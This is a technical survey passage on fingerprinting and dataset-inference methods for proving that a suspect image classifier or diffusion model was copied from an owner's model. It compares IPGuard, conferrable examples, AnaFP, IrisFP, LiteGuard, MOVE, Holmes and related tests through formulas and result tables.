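| Model | Switches at | Label at 0.505 | Label at 0.52 | Label at 0.545 | Label at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.50 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Pruned copy | 0.51 | cat | dog | dog | dog |
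| Copy trained on the source's answers | 0.53 | cat | cat | dog | dog |
| Independent model | 0.56 | cat | cat | cat | dog |

When the source model scores an image at 0.505, even light pruning changes the label, and at 0.60 every model gives the same label. At 0.52, the pruned copy keeps the source's label and the independent model does not, so the image identifies the pruned copy. It does not identify a copy trained on the source's answers, because that copy also gives a different label.

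Pruning and fine-tuning start from the source's weights, so they shift the boundary only a little. An extracted copy starts from random weights and is trained only on the source's answers to a limited set of photographs. Many different boundaries are consistent with those answers, and the copy may end up with any of them. IPGuard's images lie where these boundaries differ, so in the comparison by Lukas and colleagues, extracted copies matched the source's answers on those images hardly more often than independent models did. Cao and colleagues had tested IPGuard only against changes to the finished classifier, namely fine-tuning, partial retraining and compression.

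### Conferrable adversarial examples

Lukas and colleagues set out to find inputs that would also catch extracted copies. They wanted adversarial examples that fool the source and its copies in the same way but don't fool independent models, and called them conferrable. For an input x and a wrong label t, the conferrability score is

Confer(x, t) = (share of copies that answer t) × (1 − share of independent models that answer t).

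An example scores 0 if it fools every model or none of them, and 1 if all the copies and none of the independent models output t.

Nobody can calculate this score for copies that don't exist yet, so the owner makes some:

1. The owner trains 18 copies on the source's labels and 18 independent models on the true labels.
2. Starting from an ordinary photograph x₀, a computer searches for an altered version x′ with a low loss. No pixel value may change by more than a limit ε.
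3. The owner tries x′ on all 36 models and keeps it if its score is at least 0.95.
4. The owner stores the source's label for x′ as the key.

The search can't use the score directly, because a share of models doesn't change smoothly as the pixels change. It uses average probabilities instead. If S(x) is the average output of the 18 copies and R(x) that of the 18 independent models, then

E(x) = softmax( S(x) · (1 − R(x)) )

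gives one number per class. If the copies give "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the independent models give it 0.2, the value for "dog" before the softmax is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the independent models also give it 0.9, the value is 0.09. With M(x) for the source's output and H for cross-entropy, the loss is

H(1, largest value in E(x′)) − H(M(x₀), M(x′)) + H(M(x′), S(x′)).

The first term falls as the copies' predictions shift toward some class and the independent models' predictions shift away from it. The second rewards a change in the source's prediction from the one it gave for the original photograph, and the third keeps the copies' predictions close to the source's.

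The 0.95 cutoff is stricter than it looks. If an example fools 17 of the 18 copies and no independent model, it scores 17/18, or 0.944, and fails. Every example in the fingerprint therefore behaves perfectly on the owner's 36 models. On models outside that group, the scores were much lower. Lukas and colleagues measured examples on five new copies and five new independent models. With ε at 0.01, copies gave the source's label 85% of the time and independent models 42% of the time:

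0.85 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.49.

With ε at 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%, and the score fell to 0.24 because a larger change also fools many independently trained models. The drop from near 1 to 0.49 suggests that the examples fit the 36 models too closely, and Lukas and colleagues expect that using more models would help.

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the examples and counts how often its answers differ from the key. If the error rate is above a limit, the owner classes the suspect as independent, and otherwise as a copy. Lukas and colleagues set the limit from the behaviour of known copies and independent models. For ε = 0.025, a suspect must match 75% of the examples to count as a copy, whereas 16 matches out of 100 were enough for Adi and colleagues' abstract triggers. The threshold is higher because independent models match about half of the conferrable examples.

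The AUC of 1.0, against 0.63 for IPGuard, comes from a test with 100 examples on ten new extracted copies and ten independent models, though the paper isn't entirely clear whether there were ten of each. Even ten independent models would be too few to establish a low false positive rate, as in the TwinMark tests.

A second experiment used 100 classes of downsized ImageNet images. It is stronger evidence in one respect, because the models had different architectures. The source model was a ResNet20.

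| Design | Examples matched by a copy | Examples matched by an independent model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 97% | 47% |
| ResNet56 | 99% | 50% |
| DenseNet | 90% | 47% |
| VGG19 | 76% | 34% |
| MobileNetV2 | 97% | 61% |

The lowest-scoring copy is 15 points above the highest-scoring independent model. But the owner's 29 training models included these designs, so the table doesn't show how well the fingerprint works on a design the owner never tried.

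The operator of a copy might try to recognize the owner's test queries and refuse them. Lukas and colleagues trained a detector to do this, but it reached an AUC of only 0.67 at ε = 0.025 or less. An operator who used it would also refuse many ordinary customers' queries.

### Two ways to lose the fingerprint

Two methods of extraction did remove the conferrable fingerprint without any loss of accuracy. One was transfer learning, which had also removed most watermarks. The copier started from a network pretrained on shrunken ImageNet pictures and trained it on CIFAR-10 images labeled by the source. The copy was 89.6% accurate, against 89.3% for the source. It passed 80% after one round of training, and Lukas and colleagues suspect that it had too little left to learn from the source to pick up its weaknesses. The fingerprint survived when the copier instead used CINIC, a different collection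 with the same ten classes, so removing it this way depends on having the owner's data or something very close to it.

The other was adversarial training, in which a developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. A new network that a copier trained this way on the source's labels reached 89.75% accuracy and matched only 15% of the examples at ε = 0.025, far below the rate for ordinary independent models. But an owner can't treat a very low score as a sign of copying either, because an honest developer may use adversarial training to make a model secure. Lukas and colleagues suggest including adversarially trained copies among the owner's 18, but didn't test this.

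The fingerprint did survive when the copier had true labels for up to half of the data.

### Comparing patterns of answers

IPGuard and conferrable examples check one answer at a time. Godinot and colleagues describe several methods that compare how a model's answers relate to one another. ModelDiff (2021) pairs each photograph with an adversarial version of it, records how far the model's answer moves between the two, and compares this list with the source model's. Sample correlation (SAC), which Guan, Liang and He published in 2022, compares every answer with every other answer, using photographs that the source model gets wrong.

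This example uses three photographs and the classes cat, dog and truck. The distance between two answers is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities.

| | Source | Copy | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to photograph 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |
| Answer to photograph 2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Answer to photograph 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
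| Distance between 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Distance between 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Distance between 2 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The copy's distances differ from the source's by 0.1 on average, and the independent model's differ from the source's by 0.37. The copy is less confident than the source, but it still treats photographs 1 and 2 as alike and photograph 3 as different. With hard labels the method has less information, because each distance is either 0 or 1.

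One hundred photographs give 4,950 pairwise distances, but more photographs don't always help. ModelDiff and SAC both performed worse when Godinot and colleagues raised the number of queries from 100 to 400. The researchers attribute this to a model's answers becoming more correlated with one another as photographs are added, whether or not the model is a copy, which shrinks the gap between copies and independent models.

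DeepJudge, a 2022 framework for testing copyright claims, also starts from the owner's photographs. It alters them into adversarial examples and directly compares the outputs of the owner's model and the suspect model on those examples.

### A baseline that takes one line to describe

Godinot and colleagues asked how much more elaborate fingerprints improve on the simplest test they could think of. They give the suspect model ordinary photographs that the source model misclassifies, and count the suspect as a copy if it gives the same wrong answer. They named this test the Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH), after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike and unhappy ones are each unhappy in their own way.

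They also proved how well a single question works. An unaltered copy always gives the source's wrong answer. A different model gives another answer with a probability of at least

(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α),

where α is the source's accuracy, α′ the suspect's, and δ the share of inputs on which they disagree. The reasoning is short. Where the two disagree and the source is right, the suspect must be wrong, and that can happen on at most 1 − α′ of the inputs. All other disagreements fall on the source's mistakes, which make up 1 − α of the inputs. If both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of inputs, the result is (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.10, or 0.5. A random photograph would tell these two models apart only 15% of the time. If they disagree on 10% or less, the formula guarantees nothing.

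The table gives the share of copies that each test caught with 100 queries and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Test | Pruned copies | Copies trained on probabilities | Copies trained on the top class | Top class, with adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 94% | 64% | 12% | 2% |
| ModelDiff | 94% | 59% | 14% | 16% |
| SAC | 92% | 81% | 59% | 100% |
| ZestOfLIME | 86% | 74% | 38% | 29% |
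| Random photographs | 71% | 46% | 7% | 6% |
| AKH | 91% | 78% | 46% | 92% |

AKH comes within a few points of the best test in every column except the third, where SAC leads it by 13 points. Both use the source model's natural mistakes. An extracted copy learns some of these mistakes along with the correct answers, but it is never trained on the images that IPGuard constructs near the boundary. When Godinot and colleagues started IPGuard's search from misclassified photographs instead, the share of copies it caught rose by 10 percentage points on one benchmark.

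An earlier paper, *FBI* (2022), reported similar results. At a false positive rate of 5%, 100 ordinary images caught 95.2% of copies and IPGuard caught 66.9%. The choice of images mattered, since randomly chosen ones caught only 79.4%.

Godinot and colleagues attribute the simple test's success to the benchmarks and don't conclude that it solves the problem. Several of the tasks, such as recognizing a fine-tuned copy, were so easy that even random photographs worked. In SACBench, the benchmark that came with SAC, copies and independent models also differed clearly in how often they repeated the source's mistakes, which favors a method based on mistakes. The two groups overlapped much more in the other benchmark, ModelReuse.

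### AnaFP

Three 2026 papers by the same four researchers try to improve on these results. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents AnaFP, a method that calculates how far from the boundary each fingerprint image should lie. IPGuard sets this distance by experiment.

AnaFP starts with a photograph that the source classifies very confidently and finds the smallest change δ that alters the label. It then goes further in the same direction, multiplying δ by a stretch factor τ that has to satisfy

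1 + 2e / (c‖δ‖) < τ < m / (2L‖δ‖).

The lower limit on τ guards against missed copies. Beyond the boundary, the new label's logit lead over the old one grows at a rate c, so at the stretched image it is roughly (τ − 1)·c‖δ‖. Each of a copy's logits may differ from the source's by up to e. In the worst case the new label's logit is e lower and the old one's is e higher, so the source's lead must exceed 2e for the copy to give the new label too. The upper limit guards against false accusations. An independent model's logit for the photograph's original label leads the others by at least m, and each of its logits changes by at most L per unit of distance. The lead can therefore shrink by at most 2L·τ‖δ‖, and the model keeps the original label as long as this is less than m.

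Suppose ‖δ‖ = 1, c = 4, m = 6 and L = 1.5. If copies shift the logits by up to 0.5, τ must lie between 1.25 and 2. For shifts of up to 3, which an extracted copy might produce, τ would have to be above 2.5 and below 2, so no value works and AnaFP drops the image.

The limits would be a guarantee if the owner knew e, m and L for all possible models. Yang and colleagues estimate these values from six copies and six independent models. When they required m and L to hold for 80% of the independent models, no image qualified. For CIFAR-10 they used the median instead, which left 56 images. The upper limit then covers a typical independent model but not some others.

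AnaFP was tested on 120 copies, 20 made by each of six methods, and 120 independent models. Its AUC was 0.957 on CIFAR-10 and 0.893 on CIFAR-100. AKH, a simple baseline, reached only 0.723 and 0.802 on the same models, but it took 20 seconds to prepare, against 33 minutes for AnaFP.

### IrisFP

*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses images near the point where all the decision boundaries meet. With ten classes, it alters a photograph until the source model assigns a probability of 0.30 to one randomly chosen class and about 0.078 to each of the others. No class has a high probability, but the chosen one leads each of the others by about 0.22. For an image near a single boundary, the model might assign 0.50 to "cat" and 0.45 to "dog", so a much smaller shift would change the label.

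They then make slightly different versions of the image, each with its own target class, to get groups of five. To decide which groups to keep, they try them on nine copies and nine independent models and calculate

d = (μ_c − μ_i) / √((σ_c² + σ_i²) / 2).

Here μ_c and σ_c are the average and standard deviation of the copies' match rates, and μ_i and σ_i are those of the independent models. They keep the 40 groups with the highest d, which makes 200 queries. Each group also gets its own threshold:

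θ = (μ_c/σ_c + μ_i/σ_i) / (1/σ_c + 1/σ_i).

If copies match 90% of a group on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and independent models match 30%, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the separation d is 3.8 and the matching threshold θ is 0.70. A suspect then has to match at least four of the five images to pass a group. It counts as a copy if it passes about half of the groups.

With 120 copies and 120 independent models, IrisFP reached an AUC of 0.893 on CIFAR-10 and 0.916 on CIFAR-100 when the source was a ResNet-18. Across all the data sets and source models, the AUC ranged from 0.854 to 0.963.

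The meeting point of the boundaries contributes less to the result than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. On CIFAR-10, the initial images alone gave an AUC of 0.691, close to the 0.675 that Geng and colleagues measured for IPGuard. Grouping the images, selecting the best groups and applying a common threshold raised the AUC to 0.812, and using individual thresholds raised it to 0.893. Most of the gain came from tuning the method on known copies and independent models, as Lukas and colleagues had done.

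### LiteGuard

Training those practice models takes a lot of computation, so in *LiteGuard* the owner trains only one independent model and saves copies of it and of the source model at intervals during training. For CIFAR-100, the owner saves them every 20 rounds during the last 200 of 600 rounds. These copies behave somewhat differently from the finished models, so they can stand in for further models without extra training.

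LiteGuard also changes how the owner reads the suspect's answers. An earlier method, MetaV, trains 100 test inputs together with one network that judges all 100 answers at once. With so many numbers to adjust and so few models to learn from, MetaV tends to memorize the models. LiteGuard gives each input x its own small judge,

v(y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·y)),

where y is the model's output for x and w is a list of weights, one per class. Training adjusts x and w together so that v is close to 1 for the source and its snapshots and close to 0 for the independent model. For a small colour image and 100 classes, that means 3,072 pixel values and 100 weights for each pair, separately from all the others. The owner averages the 100 judges' scores for the suspect.

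On CIFAR-100, with 91 copies (including the source) and 100 independent models, LiteGuard had an AUC of 0.936, compared with 0.676 for MetaV. Because LiteGuard doesn't depend on classes, it also works for models that predict numbers or generate data. On four such tasks, its AUC ranged from 0.803 to 0.977.

### Why the three scores don't give a ranking

| | AnaFP | IrisFP | LiteGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
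| Practice models besides the source | 12 | 18 | 1, plus snapshots |
| Test models: copies / independent | 120 / 120 | 120 / 120 | 91 / 100 |
| AUC on CIFAR-100, all copies | 0.893 | 0.916 | 0.936 |
| AUC on CIFAR-100, distilled copies only | 0.596 | 0.927 | 0.786 |

The large differences in the last row may not come from the methods themselves. All three papers used ADV-TRA, an older fingerprint that follows a trail of altered images across several boundaries, as a comparison. On copies distilled from a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, it had an AUC of 0.561 in the AnaFP paper and 0.816 in the LiteGuard paper. The same group of researchers got both results with the same method, data and network design, so the gap probably comes from differences in the copies and independent models. IrisFP's AUC of 0.927 may also partly reflect copies that were easier to detect.

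### Do the test copies resemble real ones?

The 120 copies in the AnaFP and IrisFP tests consist of 20 each from pruning, fine-tuning, adversarial training, distillation, pruning followed by fine-tuning, and added noise followed by fine-tuning. Five of the six methods start from the source's weights, so the sample is reasonable for an owner who fears a leak or has released the weights. But a company that only sells answers through an interface mainly has to worry about distilled copies, which make up a sixth of the sample. A test that ranked the other 100 copies perfectly and guessed on the 20 distilled ones would still have an AUC of 0.917.

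AnaFP's results on CIFAR-10 show the difference.

| Copies | AUC |
|---|---|
| Pruned | 1.000 |
| Pruned, then fine-tuned | 0.989 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.983 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.979 |
| Noise added, then fine-tuned | 0.978 |
| Distilled | 0.756 |
| Pruned, then distilled (an extra test) | 0.689 |

At one threshold, AnaFP caught 80% of the distilled copies and wrongly flagged 22% of the independent models. In the earlier example of 1,000 screened models with 10 copies among them, these rates would produce about 8 correct flags and 218 false ones.

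The good result for adversarial training in the 2026 papers doesn't resolve the problem that Lukas and colleagues found. The copier in those papers continues training the source's weights with adversarial examples, while the copier that defeated the conferrable fingerprint trained a new network from scratch.

The distilled copies are probably easier to detect than many real ones. In all three papers the student learns from the source's full probabilities, but many services return only a label. All six tests in the comparison by Godinot and colleagues caught fewer copies when the copier saw only the top class. A real copier may also know about fingerprinting and prepare for it. Godinot and colleagues list such copiers as an open problem, along with operators who compress incoming pictures or add noise to the answers. None of the six copying methods was designed to defeat the fingerprint under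 test.

The independent models matter just as much, because they determine how often an innocent developer fails the test, even when nobody tries to rig it. The researchers trained them from scratch on the same public data as the source, using a handful of standard designs. Lukas and colleagues' results suggest that sharing the data makes the test harder. But many real developers start from a public pretrained network, and the tests leave out that case. In one IrisFP experiment, the source was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned it from public weights but trained the independent models from scratch, using six other designs. Two honest companies that fine-tune the same public network would start from identical weights, so their boundaries should be more alike than those of any source and independent model in this experiment.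 An owner in that position would need to add such models to the comparison or look for other evidence, such as signs that the suspect learned from the owner's private data.

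## Evidence that a model learned from the owner's data

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) bases an ownership test on the owner's private training data, which an honest competitor has never seen. Its premise is that every copy, however it was made, contains some of what the source model learned from that data. The owner looks for traces of the data in a suspect model and, as with other fingerprints, doesn't have to change the source model.

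### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Training a model on a photograph moves the model's decision boundary away from it. If a photograph of a truck is in the training set, training repeatedly raises the probability that the model assigns to "truck" for that exact image. It then takes a bigger change to make the model label the image "cat" than it would for a similar photograph the model has never seen. A student model trained on the first model's answers should inherit part of this difference.

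With white-box access, the owner can search for the smallest change that moves a photograph into each class. Maini and colleagues measure each change in three ways: the sum of the pixel changes, the square root of the sum of their squares, and the largest single change. This gives 30 distances per photograph for a ten-class model.

If the suspect model returns only labels, the owner can use a method called Blind Walk:

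1. Pick a random pattern of noise.
2. Add it to the photograph in equal steps until the label changes, or stop after 50 steps.
3. Record the distance from the original photograph.
4. Repeat with new patterns until there are 30 distances.

Blind Walk mostly gave clearer results than the white-box search. Maini and colleagues suggest this is because even a training photograph has adversarial examples very close to it, so the size of the smallest change that alters the model's prediction is weak evidence of whether the model trained on that photograph. Random walks instead measure the typical distance to the decision boundary.

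The owner then trains a small network, the regressor, on distances measured on the source model. The regressor learns to give low scores to private training points and high scores to public points that the source never saw. To test a suspect, the owner measures the distances again on the suspect model, for equal numbers of private and public points, and runs them through the regressor. The average public score minus the average private score is the effect size. A t-test compares it with the scatter of the scores:

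t = effect size / √((s₁² + s₂²) / n),

where n is the number of points in each group, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups. Suppose the effect size is 1.0 and both standard deviations are 0.8. With ten points in each group, t is 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.006. With 50 points, t is 6.25 and the p-value is below one in 100 million.

### One point against fifty thousand

Maini and colleagues use a simple linear classifier to explain why the owner should pool many points. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two parts. One part is a signal that equals y times a fixed vector u. The other is a list z of D random numbers with variance σ², which have nothing to do with the label. Training starts with all weights at zero and adds each of the m training inputs once, multiplied by its label. The weights for the random part are therefore

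w = Σ y_i z_i,

and the margin, which measures how far a point lies on the correct side of the boundary, is

m‖u‖² + y (w · z).

The second term averages zero for a fresh point. For a training point, w includes the point's own random numbers, and the sum of their squares averages Dσ². Training points therefore have a larger margin than fresh points, by Dσ² on average. The other training points add scatter with a standard deviation of about √(mD) σ².

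The paper's example has 900 random dimensions and 50,000 training points. The gap is then 900σ² and the scatter about 6,700σ², so the gap is only 0.13 standard deviations. The theorem for a single point puts the chance of a correct guess at

1 − Φ(−√(D / 2m)) = Φ(√(900 / 100,000)) = Φ(0.095) = 0.538.

The paper prints 0.526 instead. Its formula gives the chance that a training point has a larger margin than a fresh point. An owner who judges a single point by whether its margin is above or below the halfway mark is right with probability Φ(½√(D/m)) = Φ(0.067) = 0.527, which may be where the printed figure comes from. Both probabilities are only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

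Averaging over all 50,000 private points and as many fresh ones leaves the gap at 900σ² but reduces the scatter to √(2D) σ², or about 42σ². With a threshold halfway, the chance of a correct decision is

1 − Φ(−√D / (2√2)) = Φ(10.6),

so the chance of an error is about 10⁻²⁶. The size of the training set no longer appears in the formula.

### Results on four image collections

The table gives the results of Blind Walk with ten private points. The copiers who queried the source model used 500,000 unlabelled photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10.

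| Suspect model | CIFAR-10: effect size | p-value | CIFAR-100: effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source itself | 1.82 | 10⁻⁴² | 1.97 | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned source | 1.84 | 10⁻²⁷ | 1.42 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Another design, trained on the stolen data | 1.40 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.47 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Student distilled with the stolen data | 0.78 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Student trained on the source's probabilities | 1.05 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.18 | 10⁻¹ |
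| Student trained on the source's top class | 1.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.11 | 10⁻¹ |
| Student trained on invented images | 0.41 | 10⁻² | 0.41 | 10⁻² |
| Independent model | −0.40 | 0.68 | −1.79 | 1 |

On CIFAR-100, ten points were too few to detect the student models trained on the source model's outputs. For the student trained on probabilities, the owner had to reveal 40 points with Blind Walk or 20 with white-box access. For most kinds of copy, fewer than 50 points were enough for 99% confidence. Testing 100 points takes up to 30,000 queries.

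On SVHN, a collection of images of house numbers from Google Street View, the test also detected a 90.2% accurate copy made by querying the source model with pure noise. In another SVHN experiment, the test gave a p-value of 0.008 for a model trained on a separate set of images plus 30% of the owner's private ones, and 0.31 for a model trained without any private images.

Maini and colleagues treated one public ImageNet classifier as the source and used dataset inference to test two others, AlexNet and Inception V3. The test flagged both using ten data points. But ImageNet is public, so anyone can train a classifier on it without copying another model. Dataset inference can show that two models learned from the same data, which is evidence of copying only if the data were private.

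### Honest models that fail the test

The near certainty in the linear example depends on revealing all 50,000 private points. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, calculated how often the test accuses an independent model if the owner reveals only k of them:

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m))).

With 900 random dimensions and 50,000 training points, this gives:

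| Private points revealed | Chance of accusing an independent model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44% |
| 50 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 6.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.04% |

With 50 points, a threshold strict enough to limit false accusations to 1% would detect only about 5% of real copies. Szyller and colleagues also show that so many random dimensions can severely reduce the classifier's accuracy on fresh data. If the signal is weak (‖u‖ at most 1/√m and σ² above 1/(10√m)), that accuracy is at most Φ(10/√D), or 63% for D = 900. These results are for a deliberately simple classifier with a weak signal. Real networks memorize more, which is why ten points were often enough in the experiments above.

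The experimental evidence against the test is stronger. Szyller and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves. The owner trained a model on one half, and an independent developer trained a model on the other. The CIFAR-10 test images served as the public points. They did the same with CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over five runs with ten private points.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10: effect size | p-value | CIFAR-100: effect size | p-value |
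|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source itself | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.80 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Independent, trained on the other half | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.32 | 10⁻² |
| Independent, trained on the public points | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

The last row repeats the original check on honest models, which was too easy because the model tested had trained on the images used as public points and so kept them farther from its boundary. Revealing more private points strengthened the false accusation against the other independent model. *MOVE* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem with two different network designs trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10, with p-values from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷.

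An independent model can get a p-value of 10⁻⁸ without a rare coincidence, because the t-test calculates how likely the scores would be if the suspect model treated private and public points alike. The owner needs to know how likely they would be if the suspect were independent, and the two probabilities are the same only if independent models treat both groups alike. Here, the private points came from the CIFAR-10 training images and the public ones from its test images, and the independent model had learned from other training images. Even a slight difference between the training and test images could produce a tiny p-value.

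Szyller and colleagues tried two fixes on CIFAR-10. Adding some of the independent developer's images to the regressor's public examples still left the independent model with an effect size of 0.83 and a p-value of 10⁻¹¹. A larger regressor gave 0.84 and 10⁻⁷. They didn't try setting aside a random part of the owner's images before training and using it as the comparison group. An independent model is trained on neither the images set aside nor the rest, so it should behave similarly on both.

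They also prove that, with probability at least one half, two networks of the same design trained on the same kind of data have similar average margins. But the error the theorem allows can be very large for networks of practical size, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

### Copies that pass it

Adversarial training removed the conferrable fingerprint, and it can also hide a real copy from this test because it shrinks the difference between private and public points. Szyller and colleagues tested a model that a thief had adversarially trained on the owner's entire stolen training set. On CIFAR-10, the effect size was 0.12 and the p-value 0.15, so the test did not detect the theft. The model's accuracy was 86%, compared with 92% for ordinary training. The test also failed to detect the theft on CIFAR-100, where the p-value was 0.43 and accuracy fell from 73% to 60%.

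Longer walks didn't help, as the average p-value on CIFAR-10 stayed between 0.08 and 0.16 with limits from 25 to 200 steps. Someone who steals only the weights may not have enough suitable images for adversarial training, and the experiments don't cover that case.

Each test also reveals private data points to the suspect model's operator, which may be illegal for medical or insurance records. Oblivious inference, a cryptographic method, would let the owner query the model without revealing the inputs, but the operator would have to install software to support it.

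### Points that the source memorized

*VeriDIP* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the walks used in dataset inference with membership inference, a technique for guessing whether a model trained on a particular example. The simplest version uses the loss, which tends to be lower on training examples. The owner compares the suspect model's losses on private training points and on fresh points, and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. One query per point is enough if the suspect returns probabilities, whereas dataset inference takes up to 10,000 queries for ten CIFAR-10 points, by Hu and colleagues' count.

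A model's loss on most training points is close to its loss on fresh ones, so the owner looks for private points that the source model had to memorize. The owner trains 100 practice models, each on a random half of the data, and divides each point's loss in the models that didn't train on it by its loss in those that did. For example, if models that trained on a blurry photograph of a truck give "truck" a probability of 0.99 and models that didn't give it 0.40, the losses are 0.01 and 0.92, a ratio of about 90. For a clear photograph with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, the ratio is only about 3.

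The table shows how many private points the owner had to reveal to reach a p-value of 0.01. Both versions use the practice models to judge each point. The Health dataset contains insurance claims and physicians' records.

| Copy | CIFAR-10, random points | CIFAR-10, memorized points | Health, random points | Health, memorized points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source itself | 23 | 5 | 250 | 8 |
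| Fine-tuned | 23 | 5 | 200 | 6 |
| Trained on the source's answers | 87 | 5 | 2,500 | 28 |
| Trained on the answers and the true labels | 47 | 5 | 2,200 | 125 |

Hu and colleagues also trained 50 independent models for each of four data sets. For three of the data sets, these models were trained on separate data of the same kind, the situation in which dataset inference wrongly flagged honest developers' models. The independent models had p-values of around 0.1. Choosing memorized points should protect honest developers further, because a model that was not trained on an unusual photograph will usually do worse on it than on an average one. But a test that clears all 50 independent models could still have a false accusation rate as high as 6%.

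VeriDIP therefore seems to deal with the false positives, but the copies it was tested on were easy to detect because every copier had 40% of the owner's private training data. A copy made by querying the source model with unrelated photographs would probably show a weaker trace of that data.

The owner can also weaken the test by protecting the training data with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect a model. The parameter ε sets this limit. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 and ten revealed points, the p-value can't fall below 0.156, however good the membership test is. With ε = 0.5, the minimum p-value is about 10⁻¹⁴, which is too small to matter.

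### A painting style in the training data

In MOVE, the owner adds something to the training data that other developers' data are unlikely to contain. Li and colleagues repaint 10% of the training photographs in an oil-painting style and leave the labels unchanged. They train the source model on the mixture and a reference model on the original photographs. For each repainted photograph, they record how each model's predicted probabilities differ from those it gives for the original. They then train a small classifier to distinguish the source model's differences from the reference model's.

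To test a suspect, the owner applies the classifier to the suspect's differences and checks whether they look more like the source's than the reference model's do. The comparison is with a model that never saw the painted photographs, so the p-value is closer to what an owner needs. These are the p-values for CIFAR-10 copies, with 100 test images and access to the suspect's probabilities:

| Suspect model | Dataset inference | MOVE |
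|---|---|---|
| The source itself | 10⁻³⁹ | 10⁻⁷⁴ |
| Fine-tuned source | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Student distilled with the stolen data | 0.32 | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Student trained on the source's probabilities | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Student trained on the source's top class | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ |
| Student trained on invented images | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Independent model | 10⁻³⁸ | 0.98 |

Dataset inference gave the independent model almost the same p-value as the source, while MOVE did not flag it as a copy. Training on the painted photographs hardly changed the source's accuracy on CIFAR-10 (92.0%, against 91.8% without them) but lowered it by two percentage points on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. Repainted test images worked about as well as repainted training images, so the test detects the style rather than the individual photographs.

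MOVE can't protect a model that the owner has already trained, because the owner has to add the style to the training pictures beforehand. It also assumes that honest developers don't train on similar pictures. Some developers restyle photographs to make their models more robust, and MOVE might wrongly flag their models as copies if they used a similar style.

### Models fine-tuned from a public network

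Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Holmes* that MOVE stops working if the owner fine-tunes a pretrained network instead of training from scratch. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with painted photographs. It classified only 17.5% of the painted photographs correctly, compared with 88.2% for a network trained from scratch. The pretrained features probably already worked well, so the network learned little about the new style. MOVE gave an exact copy of the fine-tuned model a p-value of 0.55, so it did not detect the theft.

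Dataset inference can wrongly flag independently trained models as copies. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained networks of different designs on separate halves of CIFAR-10, and the test flagged each as a copy of the other, with p-values of 10⁻²⁸ and 10⁻⁴⁸.

Their own method, Holmes, tries to separate what the source learned from the owner's particular photographs from what any model of the same task would learn. It doesn't change the source. The owner makes two practice models:

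- The scrambled model starts as the source. The owner picks the 10% of private photographs on which the source has the lowest loss, adds a small patch to each, gives them all one chosen label and trains the model further. It still classifies ordinary photographs well but loses much of what the source had learned about those private ones.
- The sibling model starts from the same public network as the source. The owner fine-tunes it on private data without the half on which the source has the lowest loss.

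For each selected photograph, the owner subtracts the scrambled model's output from the source's and from the sibling's. The owner trains a classifier to tell these two differences apart, then subtracts the scrambled model's output from the suspect's and tests whether the classifier labels most of the results as the source's.

The sibling stands in for an honest competitor who fine-tunes the same public network on similar data. Holmes therefore addresses the false positive problem if the sibling is similar enough to real competitors. The independent models in its main tests are an easier case. The source was one version of CLIP, OpenAI's public image-and-text network, while the independent models started from another version and trained on other images. A harder test would compare models from two companies that start from the same version and train on separate halves of one image collection.

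### Evidence sets for image generators

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *Membership is Ownership* applies the same idea to these models. The owner keeps part of the training data secret as an evidence set, for example 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. To test a suspect, the owner does the following:

1. Add a random amount of noise to an evidence image.
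2. Let the suspect model predict the noise, subtract the prediction, and measure how far the result is from the original image.
3. Repeat this at 50 noise levels and take the 25th percentile of the errors as the image's score.
4. Compare the score with a threshold for that image. A separate network, trained on images that the owner's model never saw, sets the threshold so that a chosen share of unseen images, say 1%, falls below it.
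5. Count the evidence images whose score is below their threshold.

A model that never trained on the evidence set should have about 50 of the 5,000 images below a 1% threshold. If the results for the images are independent, a count of 88 or more would occur by chance less than once in a million tries, which meets the method's limit for accepting a claim.

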